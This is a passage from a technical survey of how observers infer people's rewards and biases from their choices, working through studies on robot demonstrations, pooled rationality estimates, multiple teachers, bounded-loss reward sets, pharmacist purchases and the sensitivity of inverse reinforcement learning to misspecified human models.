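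Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that such asymmetries identify both preferences and the probability that people consider each option, given assumptions about which prices can draw attention to which options. In a laboratory experiment, they recovered both from participants' final choices alone.

*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows that asymmetry can arise without inattention, when a price rise leaves people with less money to spend and this changes what they want. This effect matters little for a $1 fee but could matter a lot for rent. Symmetry can also occur when attention is limited. In a model studied in *Consider or Choose?* (2023), customers differ only in which products they consider, and introducing product B takes exactly as many customers from A as introducing A would take from B. Softmax choice with full attention does not generally have this property, even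 though it responds symmetrically to small price changes. An observer therefore needs to know whether prices or the menu changed before interpreting symmetry.

### Asking for another demonstration

People can also neglect part of a task when they are free to do it in many ways. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person guides the arm by hand and focuses on keeping the cup upright, while the cup's distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. They may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy to think about it.

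Their model gives each feature of the task its own rationality parameter. The probability of a path τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attend to it. If the product βᵢθᵢ is close to zero, the observer can't tell whether the person was indifferent or inattentive.

The robot first looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people keep a feature steady when they attend to it. To decide whether the variation is wide, it compares the variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or did not attend to the feature. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

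The analysis fits one set of values θ to both sets of demonstrations but uses different rationality parameters for each. In the first set, β is low for the neglected feature and high for the others. In the second, β is high for that feature and low for the others, assuming the person now concentrates on the feature the robot named. If the distance from the laptop still varies widely when the person is thinking about it, they probably don't care about it.

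The direction of this inference is more certain than its size, because each set still identifies only the product βθ. If the product for the laptop rises from 0.1 to 2, the person has become 20 times as attentive, but θ could be 1 or 4. The researchers tuned the high and low values of β on simulated demonstrators, so the estimated θ depends on how closely real people resemble the simulated ones.

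In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, asking about the feature the robot had identified generally worked better than asking about random features. It worked nearly as well as telling the robot which feature the demonstrator had neglected. The gain was small when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because paths that did well on the other features often did well on height too.

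Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions, in which the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues scored the paths that each learned reward ranked highest, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible true reward to 1 for the best. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

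Most of that advantage came from knowing which rationality parameter β to assume in the analysis, not from better demonstrations. The researchers used separate values of β only when the robot had named the feature, because they knew what the person was attending to only in that condition. When they used separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. When they treated all demonstrations alike, naming the feature lowered the score by 0.017. The request did change people's behavior. Nearly all of them reported concentrating on the named feature, and they let other features vary more.

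The study did not test whether the method can recognise indifference. Participants knew in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. A polite person who did not care about the laptop might still steer well clear of it just because the robot's request had mentioned it, which could mislead the robot. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters and collect new demonstrations only if the answer is yes.

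## Assuming that people share a bias or a reward

Data on other people can help an observer interpret one person's choices if the people have something in common. They may plan in the same way but want different things, or the reverse. An observer who compares a patient person with an impatient one to learn what they both want is assuming that they share a reward and differ in how they plan.

Suppose Ann picks A over B 73% of the time and Ben picks A 88% of the time, so their log-odds are 1 and 2. Ben's reward gap is twice Ann's if they have the same β, and his β is twice hers if they have the same reward. Either assumption gives only a ratio, but one outside measurement then determines the remaining values. If a known-reward task puts Ann's β at 0.5 per token, her gap is 2 tokens. Ben then has a gap of 4 tokens if they share β, or a β of 1 per token if they share the reward.

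Cal picks A only 27% of the time. If Cal plans like Ann, he prefers B by 2 tokens. If Cal wants what Ann wants, he has a β of −0.5 and tends to choose the worse option. An assistant would give Cal B in the first case and A in the second, so the assumption determines whether it treats a disagreement as a difference in taste or as a mistake.

### Borrowing a bias estimate from other people

People rarely share exactly the same β. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between treating everyone as identical and treating each person separately. It moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further for people who have provided less data.

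Suppose a person presses the better of two buttons, worth 2 tokens more than the other, in 18 of 21 trials. That gives a β of 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.3. In the population the person comes from, β has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If both the population and the sampling error follow normal distributions, the best estimate weights each number by one over its variance:

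β = (0.9/0.3² + 0.5/0.15²) / (1/0.3² + 1/0.15²) = (10 + 22.2) / (11.1 + 44.4) ≈ 0.58

The person's own result gets a fifth of the weight. This is reasonable because someone with a β of 0.5 would do at least this well about one time in seven, while only about one person in 260 has a β of 0.9 or more. If the person then picks A 82% of the time on a target task, the pooled estimate of β gives a reward gap of 2.6 tokens, compared with 1.7 from their own trials alone.

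When each person has done only a few trials, pooling improves the estimates for most people. Across this population, the typical error in β falls from 0.3 to 0.13. But someone whose β is 0.9 would get a pooled estimate of around 0.58 every time they did 21 trials, and the observer would keep overestimating how much they care about A. Pooling makes the typical error larger for people whose β is more than about 0.37 from the mean, or roughly one person in 70. More trials gradually reduce the error. For the person whose β is 0.9, the same success rate would give a pooled estimate of 0.78 over 200 trials and 0.88 over 2,000.

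The observer also has to estimate the population's spread, and the spread of the raw estimates is larger than the true spread. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.15 and everyone's estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the estimates will have a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.3²), or 0.34. An observer who used 0.34 as the population's spread would pool too little and get 0.72 for this person.

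The shape of the distribution of β in the population also matters. Suppose 80% of people have a β of 0.425 and 20% have a β of 0.8. The mean is still 0.5 and the standard deviation still 0.15. A person who scores 18 out of 21 is now about equally likely to belong to either group. Their target gap is probably either 3.5 tokens or 1.9, whereas assuming a bell curve gives 2.6, which is wrong for both groups.

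The population figures must come from tasks with known rewards, because each person observed on a task with an unknown reward adds another unknown reward gap. Pooling also doesn't show whether one person's β stays the same from task to task.

### Disagreement as a measure of skill

Developers who train language models on comparisons of answers often treat many people's judgements as if they came from one person. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out that several major projects did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. The paper instead assumes that all the teachers share a reward and that each has their own β.

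In their main example, a system learns which kinds of research paper a student needs by asking three professors to compare them. One professor, with a β of 50, almost never errs, so their answers quickly show which kind of paper is better, but not how much better. A less reliable professor's answers can show the size of the gap, because that professor makes more mistakes when the gap is small.

But the less reliable professor in the example has a β of only 0.01, and would pick the better kind of paper 50.7% of the time for a gap of 3 and 50.2% for a gap of 1. It would take about 40,000 answers to distinguish these two rates reliably. The calculation that gave the best button gap for measuring β also gives the best β for measuring a gap, which is about 0.8 for a gap of 3.

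*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) tested the idea on 21 simulated teachers with values of β spread evenly from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, choosing the most informative teacher each time led to more accurate estimates of the reward than always asking the most rational one. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a system that chose which professor to ask learned much more accurate rewards than one that asked a random professor. Some of that advantage probably came from avoiding the third professor, who answered at random.

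In both sets of simulations, the system was given every teacher's β. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead estimate skill from the demonstrations. If people share a reward, those who consistently choose high-reward actions must be the skilled ones, so a method can give their behaviour more weight when estimating the reward.

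This reasoning can be circular. Suppose ten drivers all want the faster of two roads. Nine wrongly believe that road B is faster and take it 80% of the time, while the tenth knows that road A is faster and takes it 90% of the time. If every β must be zero or more, the best fit is that road B is better, the nine are skilled and the tenth chooses at random. Measuring each driver's β on a button task would not help, because the nine may press buttons very accurately and still be wrong about the roads.

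### Limiting how much each person loses

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a model of people's errors. For each demonstrator, the observer sets an upper bound ε on how much reward that person loses compared with optimal behaviour. The observer then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds.

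Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time a demonstrator spends taking action a in state s. Their average reward is Σ r(s, a) d(s, a), and their loss under a reward r is

Loss(r, d) = max Σ r(s, a) d′(s, a) − Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

where the maximum runs over the time shares d′ that any policy could produce. The *feasible reward set* for demonstrator k contains every r for which Loss(r, dₖ) is at most εₖ. The joint set is the intersection of these sets. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. All the conditions are linear, so standard linear programming can search the set efficiently.

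Suppose someone faces a single choice between A and B and picks A 80% of the time. On average, they lose 0.2 times the reward gap if A is better and 0.8 times the gap if B is better. The table adds three people one at a time.

| Person | Picks A | Bound on loss | Values of r(A) − r(B) this allows | Values allowed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.1 | −0.125 to 0.5 | −0.125 to 0.5 |
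| Second | 60% | 0.1 | −0.17 to 0.25 | −0.125 to 0.25 |
| Third | 70% | 0.2 | −0.29 to 0.67 | −0.125 to 0.25 |

The second person picks B quite often and still loses little, so A can't be much better than B. The third person doesn't narrow the set, because their largest loss under any reward still in it is 0.7 × 0.125, or about 0.09, which is within their bound. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, a new demonstrator narrows the set exactly when some reward in it would make that person's loss exceed their bound.

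A newcomer who does things nobody else has done can be especially useful. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used N state-action pairs, and the newcomer spends a share α of their time on other pairs. A bound below α/N on the newcomer's loss is then enough to narrow the set of possible rewards. A reward of 1/N for each pair the earlier demonstrators used and 0 for every other pair makes all of their behaviour optimal, so it is still in the set. The newcomer would lose α/N under this reward, so the bound rules it out.

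### When the true reward can be recovered

If the bounds are correct, the true reward always stays in the set, but other rewards may stay too. To measure how far off these other rewards could be, Kim and colleagues take the policy that is best under the true reward and find its largest loss under any of them. If A is really better in the example, that loss is 0.125.

Their first recovery theorem bounds this loss by ε plus the total difference in time shares between a demonstrator and the best policy. The bound also holds for weighted averages of demonstrators. The first person in the table gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the bound can be loose, but it becomes useful when a demonstrator is close to optimal.

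The second theorem guarantees a loss of at most δ without requiring any demonstrator to be close to optimal. It requires that, for every reward under which the best policy would lose more than δ, some demonstrator gives grounds for rejecting that reward. This takes a comparison reward for which the best policy is in fact best and the demonstrator's loss is within δ of their bound. The best policy's score relative to the demonstrator's must also be higher under the rejected reward than under the comparison reward. An observer cannot check these conditions from the data, because they refer to a best policy that nobody has demonstrated.

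The condition also fails if the demonstrators are too unskilled. A person's losses under a reward and under its negative add up to the difference between the best and worst possible results. Even if the bound equals the person's true loss, it excludes the negated reward only if the person loses less than half that difference. Suppose there are two equally good shortcuts, and each of two commuters takes one and misses the other. Each loses exactly half of the possible benefit. If both routes were detours instead, each commuter would still lose half, so the bounds can't show whether the routes are shortcuts or detours.

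To choose one reward from the set, Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy that the observer knows or assumes to be worse. They pick the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over this baseline. In the commuters' example, a baseline that takes neither shortcut would be enough to choose the reward. Treating the baseline as worse is a further assumption about which behaviour is good.

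Kim and colleagues also prove that a softmax model with a fixed β for each person can go badly wrong even when one demonstrator is nearly perfect. Suppose one person almost always picks A, the better option, and the observer gives them a β of 5. If 22 other people always pick B and the observer gives each of them a β of 0.5, the fitted reward favours B by at least 0.5 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. The feasible set avoids this mistake if the observer gives the people who pick B a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. The softmax model fails because any positive β implies that even poor choosers lean towards the better option.

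### Tests with partly informed demonstrators

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts and compared the method with a softmax model. In one version, the first simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single shortcut. The table shows how much the best policy would lose under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

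| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Softmax | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one shortcut | Softmax | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Demonstrators with different specialities were enough to recover a good reward, even though none was close to optimal. But the softmax model used a β of 1 for everyone, even in the version where knowledge ranged from one shortcut to all 20, so the results don't show how the method compares with one that estimates each person's skill.

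In the second experiment, a small language model learned to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool, such as addition or division, and wrote a placeholder wherever another tool was needed. The model scored a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. The softmax method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

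The baseline in this test wrote the placeholder for every tool, so the demonstrators differed from it only where they were right. Maximising their advantage over the baseline therefore rewards correct tool use directly. The softmax method had no baseline to learn from, so it is unclear how much the bounds contributed.

### Where the bounds could come from

Both experiments used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with mild ones, then tightening them while watching performance on validation data and how badly the rewards violate the bounds. This could be risky because a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any bound, so bounds that are too tight never produce a contradiction. If the true gap in the three-person example were 0.4, the second person would be losing 0.16, so a bound of 0.1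 would exclude the true reward. No one could detect the mistake from the data.

Known-reward tasks could supply better bounds. In a choice between two options whose values differ by g, a softmax chooser loses an average of g / (1 + exp(βg)). This is never more than about 0.28/β, because the chooser rarely makes large mistakes and loses little from small ones. If the button task gives a β of 0.5 per token, the person loses at most 0.56 tokens per choice on average, whatever the options are worth. To allow for uncertainty in β, a careful observer could use 0.34, which is two standard errors below the estimate in the 200-trial example. This raises the bound to 0.82 tokens.

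This bound loses much of the information in the softmax model. If the person picks A 82% of the time, a bound of 0.56 allows any gap from −0.7 to 3.1 tokens, while the softmax formula gives 3. An observer who trusts softmax enough to calculate the bound has little reason not to use it to infer the reward too.

Measuring the loss directly would avoid the softmax assumption. Someone who presses the better button 73% of the time for a gap of 2 tokens loses an average of 0.54 tokens per press. The observer could repeat this on several known-reward tasks and use the largest loss as the bound, after converting it to the scale used for the target rewards. I think this is the more promising option, because it only requires that the person lose no more on the target task than on the worst known-reward task. But this can still fail, since a driver who loses little on any button task may lose an hour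 a day by believing that the wrong road is faster.

### Experts as a reference group

Economists sometimes get around this problem by finding people who are unlikely to have false beliefs about the choice. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) examines why many Americans pay more for branded painkillers than for a shop's own version with the same active ingredient. At one pharmacy chain, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29 and 100 of the chain's own tablets cost $1.99. Buyers may get something of value from the brand, such as comfort or reliability, or they may overestimate how much better it is.

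The researchers combined surveys with records of 77 million shopping trips by about 125,000 households. The average household bought national brands for 26% of its headache pills, compared with 9% for households whose main shopper was a pharmacist. Households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or doctor were 15 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's own brand, after adjusting for income, other household characteristics, and where and when people shopped.

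To treat this difference as a mistake, one must assume that pharmacists and other shoppers would get the same real benefit from a brand. If pharmacists are simply thriftier, their choices reveal nothing about anyone else's mistakes. Bronnenberg and colleagues tested several such explanations:

- Knowing about headache pills, or working in health care, did not predict buying a shop's own salt, sugar or baking soda, as general thrift would.
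- Better-informed shoppers had similar preferences to others for features the researchers could observe, such as tablets or caplets.
- Occupation still had a sizable effect among people who were no longer employed, so free samples at work can't fully explain it.
- Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and thought the shop's own brands were just as safe, education and occupation made little further difference.

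The researchers also argue that doctors probably care more than others about the quality of medicine, which would make the estimated mistake too small. These checks make a large difference in taste unlikely for headache pills, though they can't exclude one. Brands can also have placebo effects. If believing in Bayer makes it work better, an uninformed buyer gets a benefit that a pharmacist doesn't, and learning the facts could make that buyer worse off.

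The comparison doesn't always suggest a mistake. Chefs bought the shop's own brand for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. If chefs share other people's tastes, most of what shoppers pay for national brands reflects what they value.

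Even for headache pills, the percentages don't show what kind of mistake people make. Other shoppers may overrate the brands, or may value them as pharmacists do but choose less carefully, with a β less than half as large. Price changes could help distinguish the two, because careless shoppers would respond less. Bronnenberg and colleagues treat all these differences as effects of information. In their model, if everyone chose as pharmacists and doctors do and prices stayed the same, shoppers would gain the equivalent of 4% of spending on headache remedies.

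Assuming that people share tastes is harder to defend when expertise changes what they enjoy. A trained wine taster may love a wine that a beginner finds unpleasant, and the beginner is not making a mistake by avoiding it.

### Agreement about what counts as a mistake

An observer could also show people a record of someone's behaviour and ask which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people's frequent agreement about this could help reveal their shared normative assumptions, but do not measure how strong the agreement is.

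Asking people could exclude many absurd explanations. Nearly everyone would judge that the graduate student who missed a deadline had wanted to meet it, which rules out the negated reward. If a sensible account is one that matches human judgement, widespread agreement is direct evidence for it. But the agreement may not be precise enough for trade-offs, since people can agree that the student wanted to finish on time without knowing how many late nights that was worth to the student.

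Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that their judgement is correct when they share an assumption. If nine people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine rely on the same assumption, and it is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Judgements about mistakes always depend on some assumption of this kind, and adding judges who share it would not reveal an error in it.

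The assumptions also vary between groups. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An observer who asked only one of these groups could mistake a local custom for a fact about the person. Asking the person directly can also mislead, because people partly overlook their own biases and may describe their values differently when the order of questions changes.

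Agreement deserves more weight when it rests on knowledge that an observer can check. Pharmacists largely agree about which aspirin to buy, and when tested, they can usually name its active ingredient. No similar test can show whether someone who chooses 100 tokens today over 110 tomorrow is making a mistake, even if everyone agrees that they are.

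## What the identifiability guarantees require and how they fail

An observer could watch someone do a thousand tasks with known rewards, learn to predict every choice they make on those tasks, and still have no evidence about what they want on the next task. Inferring that requires some link between the tasks, and every method so far assumes that link.

### Known tasks alone leave every target reward possible

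Let a planner p be any function that takes an environment M and a reward r and returns a policy. On n known-reward tasks, the observer knows the environments M₁ to Mₙ and the rewards r₁ to rₙ, and has seen the complete policies π₁ to πₙ. On the target task, the person follows the policy π* in the environment M*. Choose any candidate reward r for the target task, and define a planner by

p(Mᵢ, rᵢ) = πᵢ for each known task, and p(M*, r) = π*

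with any output at all for other inputs. This planner reproduces everything the observer has seen and makes r the reward behind the target behaviour. Since r could be any reward, the data rule out none of them. The only exception is a candidate that would make the target task identical to a known one, because a function can't return two policies for the same input. The first theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann is the case with no known tasks.

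In the token example, the person pressed the better of two buttons 73% of the time when they differed by 2 tokens, and chose A over B 82% of the time. A planner with β = 0.5 for buttons and β = −0.5 for everything else fits both results if B is worth 3 tokens more than A. More button tasks can't rule this planner out, because they only test the part of it that applies to buttons.

A preference for simplicity counts only slightly against this planner, because the extra rule is a single "if". Milder versions of the rule are quite plausible, such as being half as careful when no money is at stake.

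### What is enough to link the tasks

The observer can restrict the planner to a family p_b, where b is a short list of numbers such as β, the present-bias factor κ and the planning horizon. Four conditions are then enough to identify the target reward:

- The person's real planner belongs to the family.
- No two values of b give the same policies on all the known tasks.
- The person has the same b on the target task.
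- For that b, no two target rewards give the same target behaviour, apart from a harmless difference such as an added constant.

The identifiability guarantees require that the known tasks leave only one possible value of b, that this value also applies to the target task, and that only one reward fits the target behaviour given that value. The first condition can be relaxed, because the known tasks only need to determine the parts of b that affect behaviour on the target task.

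The observer can check the second and fourth conditions by calculation before collecting any data. The button task fails the second if b includes a planning horizon, and a target task with several states in a single environment usually fails the fourth.

The third condition is much harder to check. Adding an option C to the target task lets the observer test the softmax formula, which requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. But this equality holds at every β, so the test can't detect whether β has changed since the button task. Detecting a change requires the target task to include an option of known value.

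### Why more environments sometimes help

Armstrong and Mindermann write in their abstract that watching a person in enough environments cannot resolve the ambiguity, though in the paper itself they write only that it may not. Rolland and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. Both claims are correct, because Rolland and colleagues fix the planner in advance. If the planner can instead be any function, it can behave differently in each environment, as in the proof above, so any reward will fit the person's behavior.

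In the park example, the answer depends on how much freedom the observer gives the planner. The person chooses the park 73% of the time when moves always work and 71% when half of them fail. The true value of Δ, the value of starting in the park instead of at home, is 1.11.

| Planners the observer allows | Values of Δ that fit both environments |
|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 1 and correct beliefs | 1.11 |
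| Softmax with any positive β and correct beliefs | Any positive value |
| Softmax with any β, positive or negative, and correct beliefs | Any value except 0 |
| Softmax with β = 1 and any belief about how often moves fail in the second environment | 0.1 or more |
| Any planner | Any value |

A single unknown parameter can undo the guarantee. Δ must be 3.1 if the person thinks a quarter of moves fail, but 0.44 if they think three-quarters do. A known-reward task can restore the guarantee by measuring the unknown parameter, provided that parameter stays the same.

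### The strategies compared

| Strategy | What it assumes | What it identifies | What it leaves open | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-reward task, then target task | The person pursues the stated reward and plans the same way on both tasks | The bias, then reward gaps in units of the payment | A constant, and any bias the known task did not provoke | Someone who is careful only when paid |
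| Same reward, different dynamics | Softmax choice with a constant β, a known γ and correct beliefs | β times the reward | A constant, the scale, the sign, and rewards for things nobody can influence | A walker who hasn't noticed that the path is flooded |
| Same reward, different discount factors | The people want the same things, and the observer knows how patient each one is | β times the reward | A constant, the scale and the sign | Wrong discount factors that still allow exactly one reward |
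| Anchor action | The observer knows β, γ, the dynamics and one action's reward in every state | All the other rewards | Nothing, if the anchor is right | Staying put is worth more in the park than at home |
| Surprise payment to stop | The payment is the only new reason to stop | β, and the value of carrying on | How far a bias distorts that value | Someone who hates leaving things unfinished |
| Delaying both options | The person trusts late payments as much as early ones | κ | Whether κ is a bias or a value | Someone who doubts that late payments will arrive |
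| Removing options | Removing an unnoticed option doesn't change what people notice | Some preferences between options | Preferences about options whose removal changes nothing | A shorter menu that makes people notice more |
| People share a bias | Everyone has the same β | Ratios between people's reward gaps | The scale and the sign | One person is more careless than the rest |
| People share a reward | Everyone wants the same thing | Ratios between people's β | The scale and the sign | Nine drivers in ten have the same false belief |
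| Limits on each person's loss | Nobody loses more than their limit | A set of possible rewards | Which reward in the set is the true one | A limit that is too low |
| Experts as a reference group | Experts and others have the same tastes | How far others depart from informed choices | What kind of mistake they make | Wine tasters and beginners |

In each of these cases, the method can fit the choices perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) argues more generally that a wrong model of decisions still leads to a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own.

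### When the model is slightly wrong

No real person follows a softmax formula exactly, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an observer who sees a person's complete policy, assumes the wrong planner, and finds a reward that would explain the policy under that planner. They compare the inferred reward with the true one by how each ranks policies. Their measure ignores scale and reward shaping (bonuses that cancel out over time). It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

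They prove that an observer can safely assume softmax choice exactly when the person acts like a softmax chooser with a slightly different reward. A wrong β is harmless on this measure because it only rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues find that a wrong β does cause a loss, because they evaluate softmax policies, whose randomness changes when the reward is rescaled.

If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, some reward that fits the behaviour perfectly is about as far from the true reward as an unrelated one. This theorem covers any planner whose behaviour does not change under reward shaping, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

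The park example shows why. Suppose the person's γ is 0.9, the observer assumes 0.89, and moves always work. This reward explains the person's behaviour perfectly under the assumed γ:

| Stay at home | Leave home | Stay in the park | Leave the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 179 | −21 | −200 |

With γ = 0.89, setting out and coming straight back is worth 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1 more than staying at home. With the real γ of 0.9, the difference is 179 − 0.9 × 200 = −1, so the best plan for this reward is to leave the park and stay at home, the opposite of what the person usually does.

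This reward is implausibly large for someone who goes to the park only 73% of the time. An error of 0.01 in γ leaves 1% of the shaping bonus uncancelled, so the remainder outweighs a real advantage of 1 only if the bonus is above 100. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and that excluding such rewards might avoid the problem if the true reward is still allowed.

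A second environment also helps, because it lets the observer detect large shaping bonuses. If the observer also sees the person act when half of all moves fail, the same error in γ gives a Δ of 1.03 instead of 1.11. The theorem does not apply to this observer, because this observer can detect shaping.

A wrong model of the dynamics causes a similar problem when rewards can depend on where an action leads. Suppose the observer thinks that half of all moves fail, but the real figure is 49%. A reward of 1,000 for arriving and −1,000 for failing averages 0 under the observer's belief but 20 in reality. This example can't arise if rewards depend only on the state and action, but large shaping bonuses can still cause errors.

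Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking, but such a reversal can do little harm. Suppose one person picks A over B 50.1% of the time and another does so 49.9% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, so their rewards are as far apart as possible on this measure. But both people are nearly indifferent, so giving either of them the wrong option would do them little harm. The measure ignores scale, so this error counts as much as reversing someone's strongest preference.

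### When the right model is not enough

A correct softmax model with exponential discounting always recovers the right ranking of policies in the environment the observer watched. This is not true for people who discount the future in other ways. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that these people's behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy. The results cover hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

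Present bias gives a simple example. A student works on a paper 73% of evenings, with β = 1, a known κ of 0.5 and a γ close to 1. Let w be how much the student enjoys an evening's work and F the later benefit. The log-odds of working are w + 0.5F, so the observer learns from the 73% rate that this sum is about 1.

| Enjoyment of the work (w) | Later benefit (F) | What the student weighs up (w + 0.5F) | Total without present bias (w + F) |
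|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −4 | 1 | −1 |

The first student should work more, and the second, who enjoys writing but will regret the result, should work less. Both behave the same way, and knowing κ does not help the observer tell them apart. If the student had no present bias, the log-odds would be w + F and the observer would know whether working was worthwhile. Changing the timing would distinguish them. If the benefit came immediately, the first student would work 95% of evenings and the second 27%.

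### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure error in the human model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ, and error in the reward by the squared distance between reward parameters.

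The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state and under every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. One example multiplies the probability of a tiny range of actions around the observed one by about a billion, and only for rewards at one extreme. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

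The encouraging result requires each action's probability to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards by at least some amount c as the parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less, raising it further never makes them choose vanilla more. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the model and the person.

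In the token example with β = 0.5, c is about 0.037 if no gap can exceed 3 tokens. Suppose the true gap is 3 tokens. The model predicts that the person will choose A 82% of the time, but they choose it 80% of the time. The divergence is about 0.001, so the bound on the error is 0.23 tokens, almost exactly the error the observer would make. If gaps could be as large as 10 tokens, c would fall to 0.0017 and the bound would rise to 1.1 tokens.

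Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. For the person who likes being in the park, an error of 0.01 in γ gives a bound of about 4, while the real divergence is about 0.00001.

Their experiments used simulated people who had false beliefs, were short-sighted or were incompletely trained, acting on grids and in a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded ten real players and trained a single policy to imitate them. They gradually moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. But the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which leaves much less ambiguity than a separate reward for every state and action.

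Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and that two rewards can be close together but rank policies in opposite ways. The first objection explains most of the disagreement between the two papers. When many rewards fit, a small error in the model can make a very wrong one fit perfectly, but when only one fits, a small error usually moves it only slightly, as in the park example with two environments. Varying the environment can therefore make the inferred reward less sensitive to errors in the model.

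### When a wrong bias model is worse than none

These bounds are most useful when the model is nearly right, and assuming that a short-sighted person is just noisy can be a large error. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including noise, optimism, overestimating one's control over events, and several kinds of short-sightedness. They used 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards, and calculated the exact probability of each reward given the behaviour.

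When the observer wrongly assumed softmax choice, the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The earlier example shows how. The left path gives 3 tokens now, and the right path gives 1 now and either 6 or 0 later, with equal prior probability. A person with β = 0.5 who looks only one step ahead goes left 73% of the time in both cases, so their choices contain no information about the later payment.

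Suppose the later payment is 6 and the person goes left four times out of five. An observer who assumes that the person looks ahead would expect them to go left only 12% of the time if the payment were 6. The observer therefore concludes that the payment is almost certainly 0, and the probability they assign to 6 falls from 50% to about 0.2%. An observer with the right model would stay at 50%.

A bias can also make the reward easier to infer. When the observer knew the exact bias, seven of the eight departures from rationality revealed more about the reward, at some setting, than perfectly rational behaviour did. Rational people often do the same thing under many different rewards, and a bias may make their behaviour differ. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars under all four, but a short-sighted driver who cared enough about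 speed left the road to overtake.

| How far ahead the driver planned | Typical probability the observer gave the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

With four rewards, 25% is no better than guessing. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments rational behaviour contains no information about the reward, while softmax behaviour identifies it completely because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the reward gap. Identifying the reward this way requires the observer to know the softmax policy exactly, including β, and real choices would only provide an estimate of it.

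In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. Even an observer who confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor did better. This supports using known-reward tasks to identify the main kind of bias, even if the estimate of its strength is rough. But Chan and colleagues caution that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model.

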